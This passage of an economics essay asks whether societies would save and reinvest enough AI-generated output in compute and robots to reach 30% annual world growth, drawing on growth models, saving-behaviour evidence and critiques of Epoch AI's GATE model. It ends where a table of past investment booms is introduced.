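# Would societies reinvest enough AI output in compute and robots for explosive growth?

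## How much reinvestment does explosive growth need?

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year. GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, and it has been growing at roughly 3%. The 30% threshold comes from Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson concluded that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly raise growth above that threshold before 2100, though he was far from certain.

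The argument for explosive growth relies partly on a feedback loop. Output that people do not consume can pay for chips, data centres and robots, which produce more output, some of which pays for more chips and robots. If people consume the proceeds instead, the loop slows down or stops. How much reinvestment the loop needs depends heavily on how much the machines produce.

### Why the loop fades today

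Economists describe the loop with one equation. Each year society puts a share s of its output Y into new capital (machines, buildings, computers) and loses a share d of its existing capital K to wear and obsolescence:

change in K per year = sY − dK

The share s is the reinvestment rate. In a closed economy, such as the world economy, it equals the saving rate, because people invest whatever they produce but do not consume. The share d is depreciation.

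*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes a baseline for the US economy without AI that gives a sense of present-day magnitudes. In that baseline, the economy holds capital worth 3.5 years of output, loses 5% of that capital a year and grows at 2% a year. These figures imply that it reinvests about 25% of output, with 17.5% replacing capital that wears out and 7% adding to the stock.

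Saving more would not speed that economy up for long, because machines need workers. Davidson gives the example of a flood of high-quality laptops, which make people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. In the Korinek baseline, the economy produces about 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, but an extra dollar of capital earns only 11.5 cents before depreciation, because the average includes what workers contribute. As capital grows and the workforce stays the same, each extra machine earns less, and more of the new investment goes to replacing old machines. Growth then returns to the rate set by technology and population. Labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows, as the research group Epoch AI argues in *Explosive Growth from AI*.

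AI and robots that could do any job would remove that limit, because the economy could then build its own workers. Doubling capital would double output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth literature, describes full automation of production as a state in which machines can self-replicate.

### The required saving rate

The simplest model of such an economy is the AK model, in which output is proportional to capital: Y = AK. Here A is capital productivity, the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. Put AK in place of Y in the reinvestment equation, divide by K, and the growth rate of capital (and so of output) comes out as

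growth = sA − d

With depreciation at 5%, growth of 30% needs sA to reach 0.35. Today's A is roughly a third, if one rounds up the 0.29 in the Korinek baseline. At that value s would have to be 105%, and no closed economy can invest more than it produces. Even a society that consumed nothing at all would grow at only 28%. The picture changes quickly as A rises:

| Capital productivity (A) | s needed for 30% growth if d = 5% | s needed if d = 20% |
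|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 105% | 150% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 71% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 36% |

With A at 1.4 and slow depreciation, an economy that reinvests a quarter of its output grows at 30% a year. The US baseline already implies about the same share for an economy growing at 2%, so people don't have to save unusually much. They still consume three quarters of what they produce, and their consumption also grows by 30% a year. The table includes a column for 20% depreciation because AI capital may be short-lived. Chips go out of date within a few years, and a capital stock made largely of chips needs constant replacement before it can grow.

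Today's value of A is only a rough guide to its value in a fully automated economy, because it includes the output of human workers but not the cost of replacing them. A's value under full automation depends on the price of a machine that does one worker's job, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate it in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. In their model, workers (human or digital) and ordinary capital together produce output, technology does not improve, and society divides its investment between digital workers and everything else. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000.

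To calculate that cost, Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and priced the same amount of computation on AI hardware of the time. They got about $15,000 per worker, which makes the required s 20% without depreciation, in line with past saving rates in Western countries. With depreciation of about 30% a year, they put it at 40%, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached. The higher figure is probably fairer, since their own cost estimate assumes a chip runs for only three years.

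Erdil and Besiroglu's result is the AK formula, with A determined by the cost of a digital worker. A cost of $15,000 corresponds to an A of about 1.5, and $150,000 to an A of 0.3. The result therefore depends on how much computation the brain performs, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. If it performs 10^16 operations a second, towards the upper end of the estimates they cite, a digital worker costs $150,000 and s has to be 100% before any depreciation. They accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at that cost. They also leave out robot bodies, though they mention that an industrial system for a job like spot welding cost around $100,000. If every digital worker had one of those, their formula would require an s of 83%. That is surely too pessimistic, because much work needs no body and a robot can work through the night, but it shows how much the required s can change.

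Falling prices, however, lower the required s. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of roughly 2.5 years for the price of computation. At that pace, the price falls tenfold in a little over eight years. Each tenfold fall in the cost of a digital worker cuts the required s by a factor of five.

### What Davidson assumed

Davidson gives no value for s, the share of output reinvested, so his explosive-growth result does not assume extreme thrift. He uses the standard reinvestment equation and applies it to the stock of AI robots as well. He remarks in a note that s may depend on many other factors in more sophisticated models.

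He can leave s open because his main mechanism is stronger than the AK model. AI workers do research as well as production. Research improves technology, which every factory can use at once, so doubling the inputs that output can buy more than doubles output. In the formula, A rises as the economy grows. The growth rate of A adds directly to output growth, and a higher A also raises capital growth, which is sA − d. If better technology alone contributes 10 points of growth, capital has to grow at only 20% for output to grow at 30%. With A at 0.7 and d at 5%, the required s then falls from 50% to 36%.

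Davidson's toy model of increasing returns is Y = K^α with α above 1. Without depreciation, growth in that model accelerates for any positive reinvestment rate s. The research estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply an α of about 1.32. At that value, capital that starts growing at 10% a year reaches 30% after about 21 years. Halving s halves the starting growth rate, and reaching 30% then takes about 52 years. In this model, a low reinvestment rate delays explosive growth, possibly by decades, but doesn't prevent it.

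Depreciation sets a minimum for s. If sA is initially smaller than d, the stock of machines shrinks and growth never begins to accelerate, unless technology improves by some other route. With A at a third, the minimum s is 15% when capital loses 5% of its value a year, and 60% when it loses 20%. The value of s can therefore matter even in a model with increasing returns.

Davidson lists AI's possible effect on the saving rate among other ways AI could speed up growth, and calls these more speculative than his main mechanism, the replacement of labour by capital. Appendix A of his report lists fourteen objections to explosive growth or to his evidence for it, ranging from tasks that resist automation to the poor quality of ancient data, but none concerns willingness to save. The most relevant remark in his main text is that individuals can adjust to 30% annual increases in wealth and want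 more. This bears on whether people could absorb such growth, but is little evidence of whether they would put off consumption to get it.

Holding s constant amounts to assuming that people's reasons to raise it and to lower it cancel out. At 30% growth a year, income multiplies about 700-fold in 25 years, and anyone who expects that has a reason to consume more now. But AI could also push s up by raising the return on investment and concentrating wealth among people who save a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu mention forces in both directions but don't estimate their net effect.

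### What the reviews and later models assume

In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones called 30% growth very unlikely. He doubted that an economy could install so much new equipment so fast, but did not argue that people would refuse to save. He argued that doubling productivity every two and a half years almost surely means replacing the existing capital, as airports once replaced stables, and that the owners of the old equipment will resist.

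A higher d in the formula captures part of this objection. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year because something better has come along, the required s is 39% even with A at 1.4. Jones also worries that A, the output per unit of capital, may fall as capital accumulates. More self-driving cars, for example, will not get anyone across town faster and may just cause congestion. If many goods are like that, the AK model is wrong however much people save.

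Davidson replied that large gains might need little new infrastructure. Raising average consumption from about $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some rich people already have would multiply GWP per person by 100. AI experts in medicine, law or teaching could multiply services without rebuilding cities. This is in effect an argument for a high A. It is stronger for expert services than for rich people's houses and travel, which need a lot of physical capital.

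Davidson's more recent work gives saving a minor role. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that feed into one another and an economic loop in which higher output finances further research. In a column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four authors write that only three quantities decide whether growth becomes explosive: labour's share of income, how steeply returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI automates. If automation is equal across sectors, the threshold for explosive growth is 13% of tasks automated.

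The saving rate is not on that list, for much the same reason that any positive s is enough in Davidson's toy model. The condition determines whether growth accelerates without limit, but not when. The column adds that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to reach explosive growth, and the amount people reinvest could matter a good deal over that time. The 13% figure also depends on the assumption that tasks still left to humans do not hold back the rest, which the four authors regard as an important simplification.

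*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the source of the US baseline, uses a fixed rule for capital instead of modeling saving decisions. For every 1% by which the gross return on capital exceeds its no-AI level, the capital stock is 3% larger. Korinek and colleagues do not split output between consumption and investment, partly because some of the capital might come from abroad.

In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15.4% a year, still only half of Davidson's threshold, and GDP ends up 32% above its no-AI path. That GDP gain depends heavily on the assumed supply of capital. It shrinks to 21% if the capital stock responds by 1% instead of 3%, and grows to 43% if investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

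The schedule does not show how much investment the scenario requires. The published figures imply that the US capital stock grows by about 60% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. At 5% depreciation, that requires gross investment averaging some 70–75% of GDP over those years, against about 25% on the no-AI path. Foreign savers could finance part of this for one country, but the world as a whole cannot borrow from abroad. The incentive to invest this much is a rise in the net return on capital from 6.5% to 8.3%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no equation linking the return on capital to the economy's growth rate. They expect that adding one could raise the return substantially, and they plan to add it in a later version.

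## Would people choose to save that much?

Households, firms and governments choose the reinvestment rate s, which has so far been taken as given. People who expect to be far richer later have a reason to consume now instead of investing. If most of them do, savings become scarce and interest rates rise, so new data centres and robot factories have to earn much more to attract funding. The expectation of future wealth would then hold back the investment that could produce it.

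Few critics of explosive growth make this argument explicitly. Benjamin Jones and Samuel Hammond, the sceptics in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, argue from bottlenecks and physical limits. The economist Seth Benzell made one of the few direct comments on saving in The Unjournal's evaluation of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones. He praised the paper but thought its treatment of how people choose their saving rates could be stronger.

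### How people respond to a high return

The argument for consuming now leaves out the reward for waiting. Where machines can build more machines, giving up a little consumption today buys a great deal later. Economists weigh the two considerations with a rule for how fast people want their consumption to grow:

growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate. The discount rate ρ is how much less people value wellbeing for each year it is delayed. The smoothing parameter η measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption steady over time. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1, a quarter as much if η is 2, and a sixteenth as much if η is 4.

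A higher return r affects saving in two opposing ways. Each dollar saved buys more future consumption, which is a reason to save more. But a higher return also makes savers richer over their lifetimes, so they can consume more now and still have more later. The larger η is, the more the second effect matters.

In the AK model, r equals capital productivity minus depreciation, or A − d. Take A at 0.67, d at 5% and ρ at 2%. Then r is 62%, and the results depend heavily on η:

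| η | Growth | s | A needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 97% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 30% | 52% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 15% | 30% | 1.27 |

When A is large, s ends up close to 1/η. People with a strong preference for even consumption (a high η) consume most of what the economy produces, as the objection predicts. But as A and the return on saving rise, they keep investing a roughly constant share of output, and that share produces more growth.

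This makes the cost of a digital worker at least as important as η. At $15,000 per worker, which corresponds to an A of about 1.5, growth would be 36% even with η at 4. At $150,000, where A is about 0.3, growth would be only 23% with η at 1, even though people would save more than 90% of output.

Most evidence on η comes from how consumption responds to interest rates. *GATE* (2025), the paper describing Epoch AI's model of AI automation, cites a meta-analysis of 2,735 estimates by Havránek and colleagues. The US mean implies an η of about 1.7, and *GATE* uses roughly 1.5. In the example above, an η of 1.7 gives growth of 35% and an s of 60%.

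Reinvesting 60% would be enough for explosive growth, but it is more than double what the US economy reinvests today. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because the estimates come from economies where interest rates move by a few percentage points, and nobody has observed households facing a real return of 62%. The rule also describes people who plan far ahead and can borrow and save freely, which many households cannot do.

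### Could saving fall fast enough to stop the acceleration?

The table holds technology fixed. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek show that if A keeps improving and η stays below some fixed limit, saving can't fall quickly enough to prevent growth from accelerating. They accept that the saving rate may rise or fall.

The argument follows from the consumption rule. It assumes no depreciation, so r equals A. If A grows at a constant rate, r grows exponentially. People choose a consumption growth rate of (r − ρ)/η, so that rate eventually grows exponentially too. A higher η lowers the rate at every date, but it still rises without limit. Consumption can't keep accelerating unless output does too, so people must be investing enough to make output accelerate.

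Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a similar result in *Data-Driven Automation* using a different model, in which economic activity generates data that make AI better at more tasks. When they add households that choose between consumption and saving, growth still explodes in finite time, even if capital wears out quickly.

Neither result gives a date for 30% growth. Suppose A starts at a third and improves by 2% a year, with d and ρ as before. Under the consumption rule, consumption growth reaches 30% after about 22 years if η is 1.5 and about 67 years if η is 4. If A improves by 10% a year, these times fall to about 4 and 13 years. If technology stops improving before A reaches the level in the table's last column, growth settles below 30%.

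Trammell and Korinek's result holds unless η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. Suppose η doubles whenever consumption doubles. If r is constant, people then want their consumption to rise by the same dollar amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If r instead rises by 2% a year, consumption growth eventually settles at around 2%.

An η that rises like this amounts to satiation, where people run out of things they want. The available evidence suggests that η instead falls as incomes rise. According to *GATE*, Havránek and colleagues found that households in richer countries are more willing to shift consumption over time, which means a lower η. However, their data cover only today's incomes, and explosive growth would soon take people far beyond those.

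Trammell responds to the satiation worry by arguing that new goods keep appearing. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian long ago predicting that people would soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy. Trammell expects this to continue, though he said it could go either way.

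The economist Alex Imas, who took part in the same interview, said automation could shrink the economy through a collapse in demand only if the owners of capital had a hard limit on their wants and also left their unspent money uninvested. Imas finds that combination implausible. But a shrinking economy is a much more extreme outcome than growth staying below 30%, and Imas also pointed out that reaching that limit would lower the return on capital and so weaken the incentive to invest.

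### Who receives the income

The consumption rule treats society as one household, but people differ in how much they save. Trammell and Korinek cite Berg and colleagues (2018), who emphasise that people living mainly on wages save less than people living mainly on capital income. If automation moves income from workers to owners, the average saving rate could rise even if no one saves a larger share of their own income.

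Some evidence for this comes from the United States. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) used tax records to show that saving by the top 1% has surged since the 1980s. But it found that this money financed much of the rise in middle-class debt before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards. When one household's saving pays for another's consumption, s doesn't rise. More saving by the rich would speed up growth only if it paid for chips, factories and robots.

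High returns would also make differences between savers matter much more. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that people who persistently save more will eventually be among those with the highest incomes. Today this process is partly self-correcting, because accumulating capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, but full automation would remove that correction.

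If, in the example above, people with η at 1 own a tenth of all capital and people with η at 4 own the rest, then with r at 62% the first group's wealth grows by 60% a year and the second's by 15%. The whole economy starts out growing at about 20% a year. Its growth rate passes 30% after a little over three years, and after five years the first group owns half of all capital. With r at 5%, reaching half would take them about a century. This shift in wealth is probably the best reply to the objection that people wouldn't save enough, since a fairly small group of enthusiastic investors could be sufficient if they keep what they earn.

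In overlapping-generations models, however, the young save out of their wages and the old live off what they saved, so the capital belongs to people who are about to spend it. Trammell and Korinek mention Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) and Benzell and Ye (2024), who focus on cases where retirees with high discount rates own most of the capital.

In such a model, automation can reduce investment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and pays 60 in wages, and young workers save a third of their wages, or 20. Automation then doubles output to 200 but cuts wages to 30. The young save 10, so investment halves and the next generation starts with less capital, while retirees consume the gains. If wages fall to zero, the young can't buy any machines from the old, and nobody invests.

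This seems the most serious version of the saving objection, because it doesn't require anyone to be satiated or to have an unusually high η. Its weak point is the assumption that owners use up their wealth before they die. Trammell expects parents to start passing on more of it earlier, and a growing share of income to go to family trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly. Ownership of US companies is also far more concentrated than a model of ordinary retirees implies. According to Trammell, 42% of Americans own no stocks, and the Gini coefficient of stock ownership (0 under perfect equality, 1 if one person owns everything) appears to be well over 0.9.

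Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy where capitalists keep saving. Workers consume their whole wage, while capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. As AI shifts income to capitalists, they save more, and the interest rate needed to sustain a large capital stock falls. During the investment boom, though, the interest rate rises, and capitalists cut their own consumption to pay for the new machines.

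In Caballero's model, investors with accurate expectations never start an investment boom. The economy stays at a low level of AI capital, even though a high level could sustain itself. Only a period of overoptimism can move the economy to the high level, and if investors lose their optimism too early, it falls back. The model supports the idea that owners would save enough for a large build-out, but it is not a model of explosive growth because it limits how much AI capital firms can deploy.

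### Taxes on capital income

If an economy relied on a few wealthy savers, governments would face pressure to tax them. In the example with η at 2, a 50% tax on capital income halves savers' return from 62% to 31%. Growth falls from 30% to 14.5%, and s falls from 52% to 29%. The machines are as productive as before, but people have less reason to buy them. Returning the revenue in equal payments to everyone doesn't change this, because the tax still lowers the return on each extra dollar saved.

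Because saving affects long-run growth in an automated economy but hardly does today, Trammell expects capital taxes to do much more economic harm than they do now. A flat tax on consumption would avoid this problem because it takes the same share of consumption every year, so people gain nothing by consuming sooner. But Trammell points out that it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, and preventing that is one of the main reasons to tax capital.

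Investors could also escape a tax by building elsewhere. Trammell imagines someone who owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and directs all new investment to the one with lower taxes. The low-tax country would have twice as much of that capital as the other after around a decade if the interest rate were 5%, and after a year if it were 100%. Investors could build robot factories even in places without a skilled local workforce. High capital taxes in a single country would therefore mostly change where growth happens, and using them to hold world growth below 30% would take broad international agreement.

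### Saving before AI arrives

The analysis so far applies once machines earn very high returns. Before then, people may expect to become rich while the investments open to them still pay ordinary returns. The consumption rule implies that r must equal ρ plus η times expected growth. With η at 2 and ρ at 2%, people who expected 30% growth to begin at once would want a 62% return before they saved anything extra. The temptation to consume early should therefore be strongest in this period, and it could delay the data centres that advanced AI depends on.

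Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test whether investors expect transformative AI soon. If they did, the three argued, long-term real interest rates would be high. That holds whether investors expect prosperity or extinction, since people who expect to die also have little reason to save. Yet real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or investors are badly underestimating it. Either way, expectations of AI riches were not yet discouraging saving much.

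Later evidence fits the simple rule less well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around major AI model releases. In the July 2026 version, which covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected general AI sooner. If good news about AI made people want to consume more now, yields should have risen.

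In a simple model with one representative investor, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, slightly less likely. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to lower investors' growth expectations, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including Caballero's that AI enriches people who save a lot. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also questions the pessimistic interpretation, arguing that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

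The economist Caleb Maresca offers a third explanation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, households differ in wealth. As growth rises from 2% to 11%, the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

The kind of model released also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download. Because changes in bond yields have so many possible explanations, they are weak evidence of whether people would fund an AI build-out. A low yield may mean that people are eager to save, or that they want a safe place for their money and are avoiding riskier investments such as chip factories.

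*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) shows that high interest rates are just as ambiguous. In this earlier model, AI takes over all human work on arrival, and each household receives AI workers in proportion to its wealth at that moment. Households therefore have a reason to save before AI arrives, even though they expect 30% productivity growth afterwards.

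One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% in Maresca's baseline scenarios, compared with about 3% without the competition for shares. Yet households save more, which lowers the return on capital in production. They accept the lower return because owning capital also gives them a claim on future AI workers, and bonds must pay much more to compete. So the high interest rates expected under the saving objection can also occur when people save unusually large amounts.

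Maresca's numbers depend on a fixed total amount of AI labour, so the extra saving is a zero-sum contest for shares of it. In the arguments for explosive growth, saving pays for additional AI workers, so it also increases output. The special motive to save ends once AI arrives and households have their shares. After that, how much they invest depends on the return, on η, and on who owns the machines.

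## Why does Epoch AI's GATE model invest so much, and is that realistic?

The calculations so far took the productivity of machines as given and worked out how much people would save. In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in March 2025, investment makes AI more capable, and more capable AI raises the return on investing. With the default settings, at least 20% of GWP goes into AI immediately. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports optimal investment of $25 trillion for 2025, over 100 times the $200 billion a year the model starts from.

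### From investment to growth

In GATE, investment pays for AI chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient. Both increase effective compute, which is the number of operations the chips can perform, adjusted for how well the software uses them. Better software raises the effective compute of chips already running, while better chip designs only help new chips.

The economy uses some of this compute to train AI models and the rest to run them as digital workers on the tasks they can do. AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start, and this share grows with the logarithm of training compute until AI can do every task, at around 10^36.5 operations. That is some 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation.

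Human and digital workers then produce output together with ordinary capital. Tasks complement each other, so work that only people can do limits total output. As AI takes over more tasks, this bottleneck eases and the economy becomes more like the AK model. GATE leaves out other ways AI could raise productivity, such as general scientific research, which by itself makes the model's projected growth too slow.

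In GATE, a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises people's wellbeing over time, divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. By default, the planner knows exactly how much compute each step of automation will take. The discount rate ρ is 5%, compared with 2% in the earlier examples, and the smoothing parameter η is 1.45.

This planner is, if anything, impatient, so the huge investment comes from the high returns on AI in the model. The 5% comes from studies of the rates governments use to discount future costs and benefits. Those rates often already include an allowance for people being richer later, so including η as well counts it twice. If consumption grew by 23% a year, the planner would require a return of about 38% on any investment.

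Building quickly is also expensive. The cost of new capital rises with the amount the planner adds in a year, and it rises far more steeply for chips than for ordinary capital. The formulas and default settings in *GATE* imply the following average costs, as multiples of the normal price:

| Added in one year, as a share of the existing stock | Ordinary capital | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.3 |
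| 50% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 10 |
| 200% | 2 | 39 |

If the planner is already adding 100% to the stock of chips each year, spending 100 times as much would add only about 420%. Much of the $25 trillion would therefore pay for expanding the stock quickly. GATE also assumes that chips depreciate by 30% a year.

### Where the $25 trillion comes from

Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's willingness to pay by the size of the payoff. The world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. This would attract private investors, but a planner gains only from extra output, not from income moving from workers to the owners of machines. The extra output happens to be of a similar size. In GATE's production function, doubling the supply of labour raises output by 57%, or more than $60 trillion a year. Getting that extra output six months sooner would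 be worth more than $25 trillion, before any discounting.

The share of output invested in AI is different from the total reinvestment rate, s. *GATE* puts the world's gross saving at about 27% of GWP, nearly all of which now pays for ordinary capital. Suppose the planner invests 24% of GWP in AI, the share Potlogea and Ho report. If all of that came out of ordinary investment, s would stay at 27%. If it all came out of consumption, s would rise to about 50% and people would have to consume a third less. In the model, s falls somewhere between the two. According to the launch post for *GATE*, the planner moves substantial resources out of conventional capital and into chip factories and data centres.

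Letting ordinary capital run down reduces output only slightly at first. By default, GATE assumes that the world has $450 trillion of ordinary capital, which depreciates by 6.5% a year. Diverting $25 trillion from replacing it would shrink the stock by about 5.5% in a year, but output by only about 2%. A planner who expects great wealth soon can tolerate worn roads and old machines. The planner can't neglect ordinary capital for long, though, because digital workers need it to work with. With η at 1.45, the consumption rule from the previous section implies that s would eventually approach 70% if capital became extremely productive.

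### Do more cautious assumptions bring investment down?

Under GATE's default settings, economic growth reaches 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho call the near-term figures far too aggressive to be plausible. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the model's assumptions, not its own predictions, and warns that the numbers are unreliable. In *AI in 2040*, Epoch staff members Sevilla and Edelman expect growth of about 10% a year by 2035.

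Potlogea and Ho tried three changes that might lower the model's investment. The first accounts for research benefits that investors can't capture because competitors copy ideas and customers enjoy lower prices. They had the planner count only a tenth of each dollar's effect on research, but investment in 2025 barely changed.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the adjustment applies to research but not to chips, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip. Real AI companies would probably have to share that benefit with their customers too, if they compete on price.

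The second change makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. Together with the research adjustment, this lowers initial AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, which is still some $16 trillion a year.

Even here, the planner is uncertain only about the ceiling on automation. All the automation paths it considers are identical until some of them level off, so it still knows how much compute it takes to reach that point. Real investors don't know this. *GATE* allows a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations for full automation, a factor of 100 million, and an investor who thought the higher figure might be right would have much less reason to invest quickly.

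The third change stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs, so the remaining human work limits output more. With all three changes, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

### The planner and the market

In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub pointed out that a planner's choice matches what markets would do if markets are complete and competitive and researchers receive the full value of their ideas. He thought the planner was a reasonable starting point, but wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and market structure, which can push investment away from the planner's choice and greatly affect how soon automation arrives.

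Firms that can't capture the benefits of research invest too little, but Golub noted that firms racing for a monopoly may invest too much. He also doubted that society does too little AI research, since others would bear some of the harm that AI companies risk causing.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin disagreed more bluntly with the default forecast. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Fradkin and Benzell, 2025), both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell found that even the most pessimistic settings he could enter produced 10% growth by 2030. He also pointed out that competing labs duplicate each other's training runs, which a single planner would never do. Fradkin guessed that the market invests too little on balance, because firms' inability to capture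 the benefits of research matters more than racing between labs.

Benzell would rather let users set the saving rate. He thinks the planner's preferences do little except determine that rate, and that they determine it unrealistically. Governments can change national saving by running larger or smaller deficits, and a model with a single planner can't capture the effect of income moving from workers to owners. He also suspects that GATE understates how much people would cut their saving if they expected to be richer later.

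A fixed saving rate would make GATE more transparent, but a planner could still produce the model's strangest result. Even with the rate held at 27%, the planner could put 24% of GWP into AI by investing very little in anything else. A realistic figure would also require a better account of how investors choose between AI and other assets.

While some reviewers found GATE too aggressive, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought it wasn't aggressive enough. In *Comments from Ryan*, he praised its treatment of how income from automation pays for more chip factories. But he thought it effectively left out AI systems far faster or better than people, and he called the assumptions behind this omission fatal. Even the 95th-percentile scenario on GATE's website was much less aggressive than the course he considered most likely.

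Potlogea and Ho reply that being criticized from both sides supports a moderate position. This is only partly convincing, because the objections concern different parts of the model. Greenblatt may be right about how fast AI can improve, and Fradkin and Benzell may also be right about how slowly the rest of the economy can respond.

### Uncertain returns and slow construction

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI later gave a more concrete reason why real investors wouldn't follow the planner. They argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that investors who are unsure of their returns will expand in steps. These investors would multiply compute by ten, sell the resulting products, and see whether the next step looks worthwhile, rather than multiply compute by 1,000 at once. Edelman and Ho called GATE's $25 trillion optimum dubious.

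Larger investments also take longer. A company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months. A data centre costing tens of billions takes two or three years, and investment of around $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four or five. Edelman and Ho estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the AI model. By their estimate, a company following the trend at the time would have had a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but these delays would push that back to around 2035.

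This slows investment in a different way from the adjustment costs in GATE, where spending more always speeds up expansion and new chips come into use within the year. If a factory takes four years to build whatever investors pay, they must wait longer to learn whether the previous step paid off. Going from $200 billion to $25 trillion takes a little over two tenfold steps. If investors waited for the results of each step, the whole increase would take very roughly a decade.

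Edelman and Ho accept that the delays could shrink. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas such projects typically take one to two years, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Better forecasts of AI's economic value could also let investors commit to the next step before the previous one pays off.

So far the predicted slowdown is hard to see. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November, Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho had estimated for its stock of compute. But the longest delays they predict are for larger investments than these, so these figures are not yet a strong test of their argument.

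### Does the world underinvest, or is the model wrong?

Potlogea and Ho treat their result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, which they say should be weighed against the harm AI development might do. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They suggest several reasons for the gap, including expected regulation, punitive taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and a tendency to assume that life will go on as normal, but they say they can't identify the main one.

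Errors in the model probably explain most of the hundredfold difference. Investors wouldn't capture all the benefits of AI, but that can't easily account for so large a gap, because even an investor who expected to keep only 2% of $50 trillion a year would expect to earn $1 trillion a year. It seems more likely that investors doubt that spending trillions now would bring full automation soon. GATE leaves out one of the best reasons for doubt, because it assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots. The launch post attributes some of the model's unrealistic results to this assumption, including the immediate jump in AI investment.

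A second planner model gives far less investment in AI. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE, a model of climate and the economy. If AI resembles earlier information technology, the planner in their DICE-AI model puts 3.3% to 3.7% of output into AI by 2100, depending on climate policy. If AI brings something like a new industrial revolution, the share is 5.1% to 12.7%. The lower end applies when climate policy is weak, because damage from warming reduces the return on AI capital.

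Having a planner choose investment therefore doesn't by itself lead to a 24% share. The assumed power of AI matters much more. Ye and colleagues set their model so that income per person grows by 2.1% a year in the first case and 4.1% in the second, and AI never replaces all labour in either. Because these settings rule out explosive growth, their results are not evidence against it.

Despite GATE's flaws, the world may still be investing too little in AI. If the true optimum were a tenth of GATE's figure, it would still be $2.5 trillion a year, more than ten times the spending the model starts from.

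## What do past investment booms and today's AI spending show?

Several societies have reinvested far more of their output than the roughly 27% the world reinvests today, and some did so for decades. The table lists economy-wide cases alongside a boom in one technology and a wartime mobilisation.

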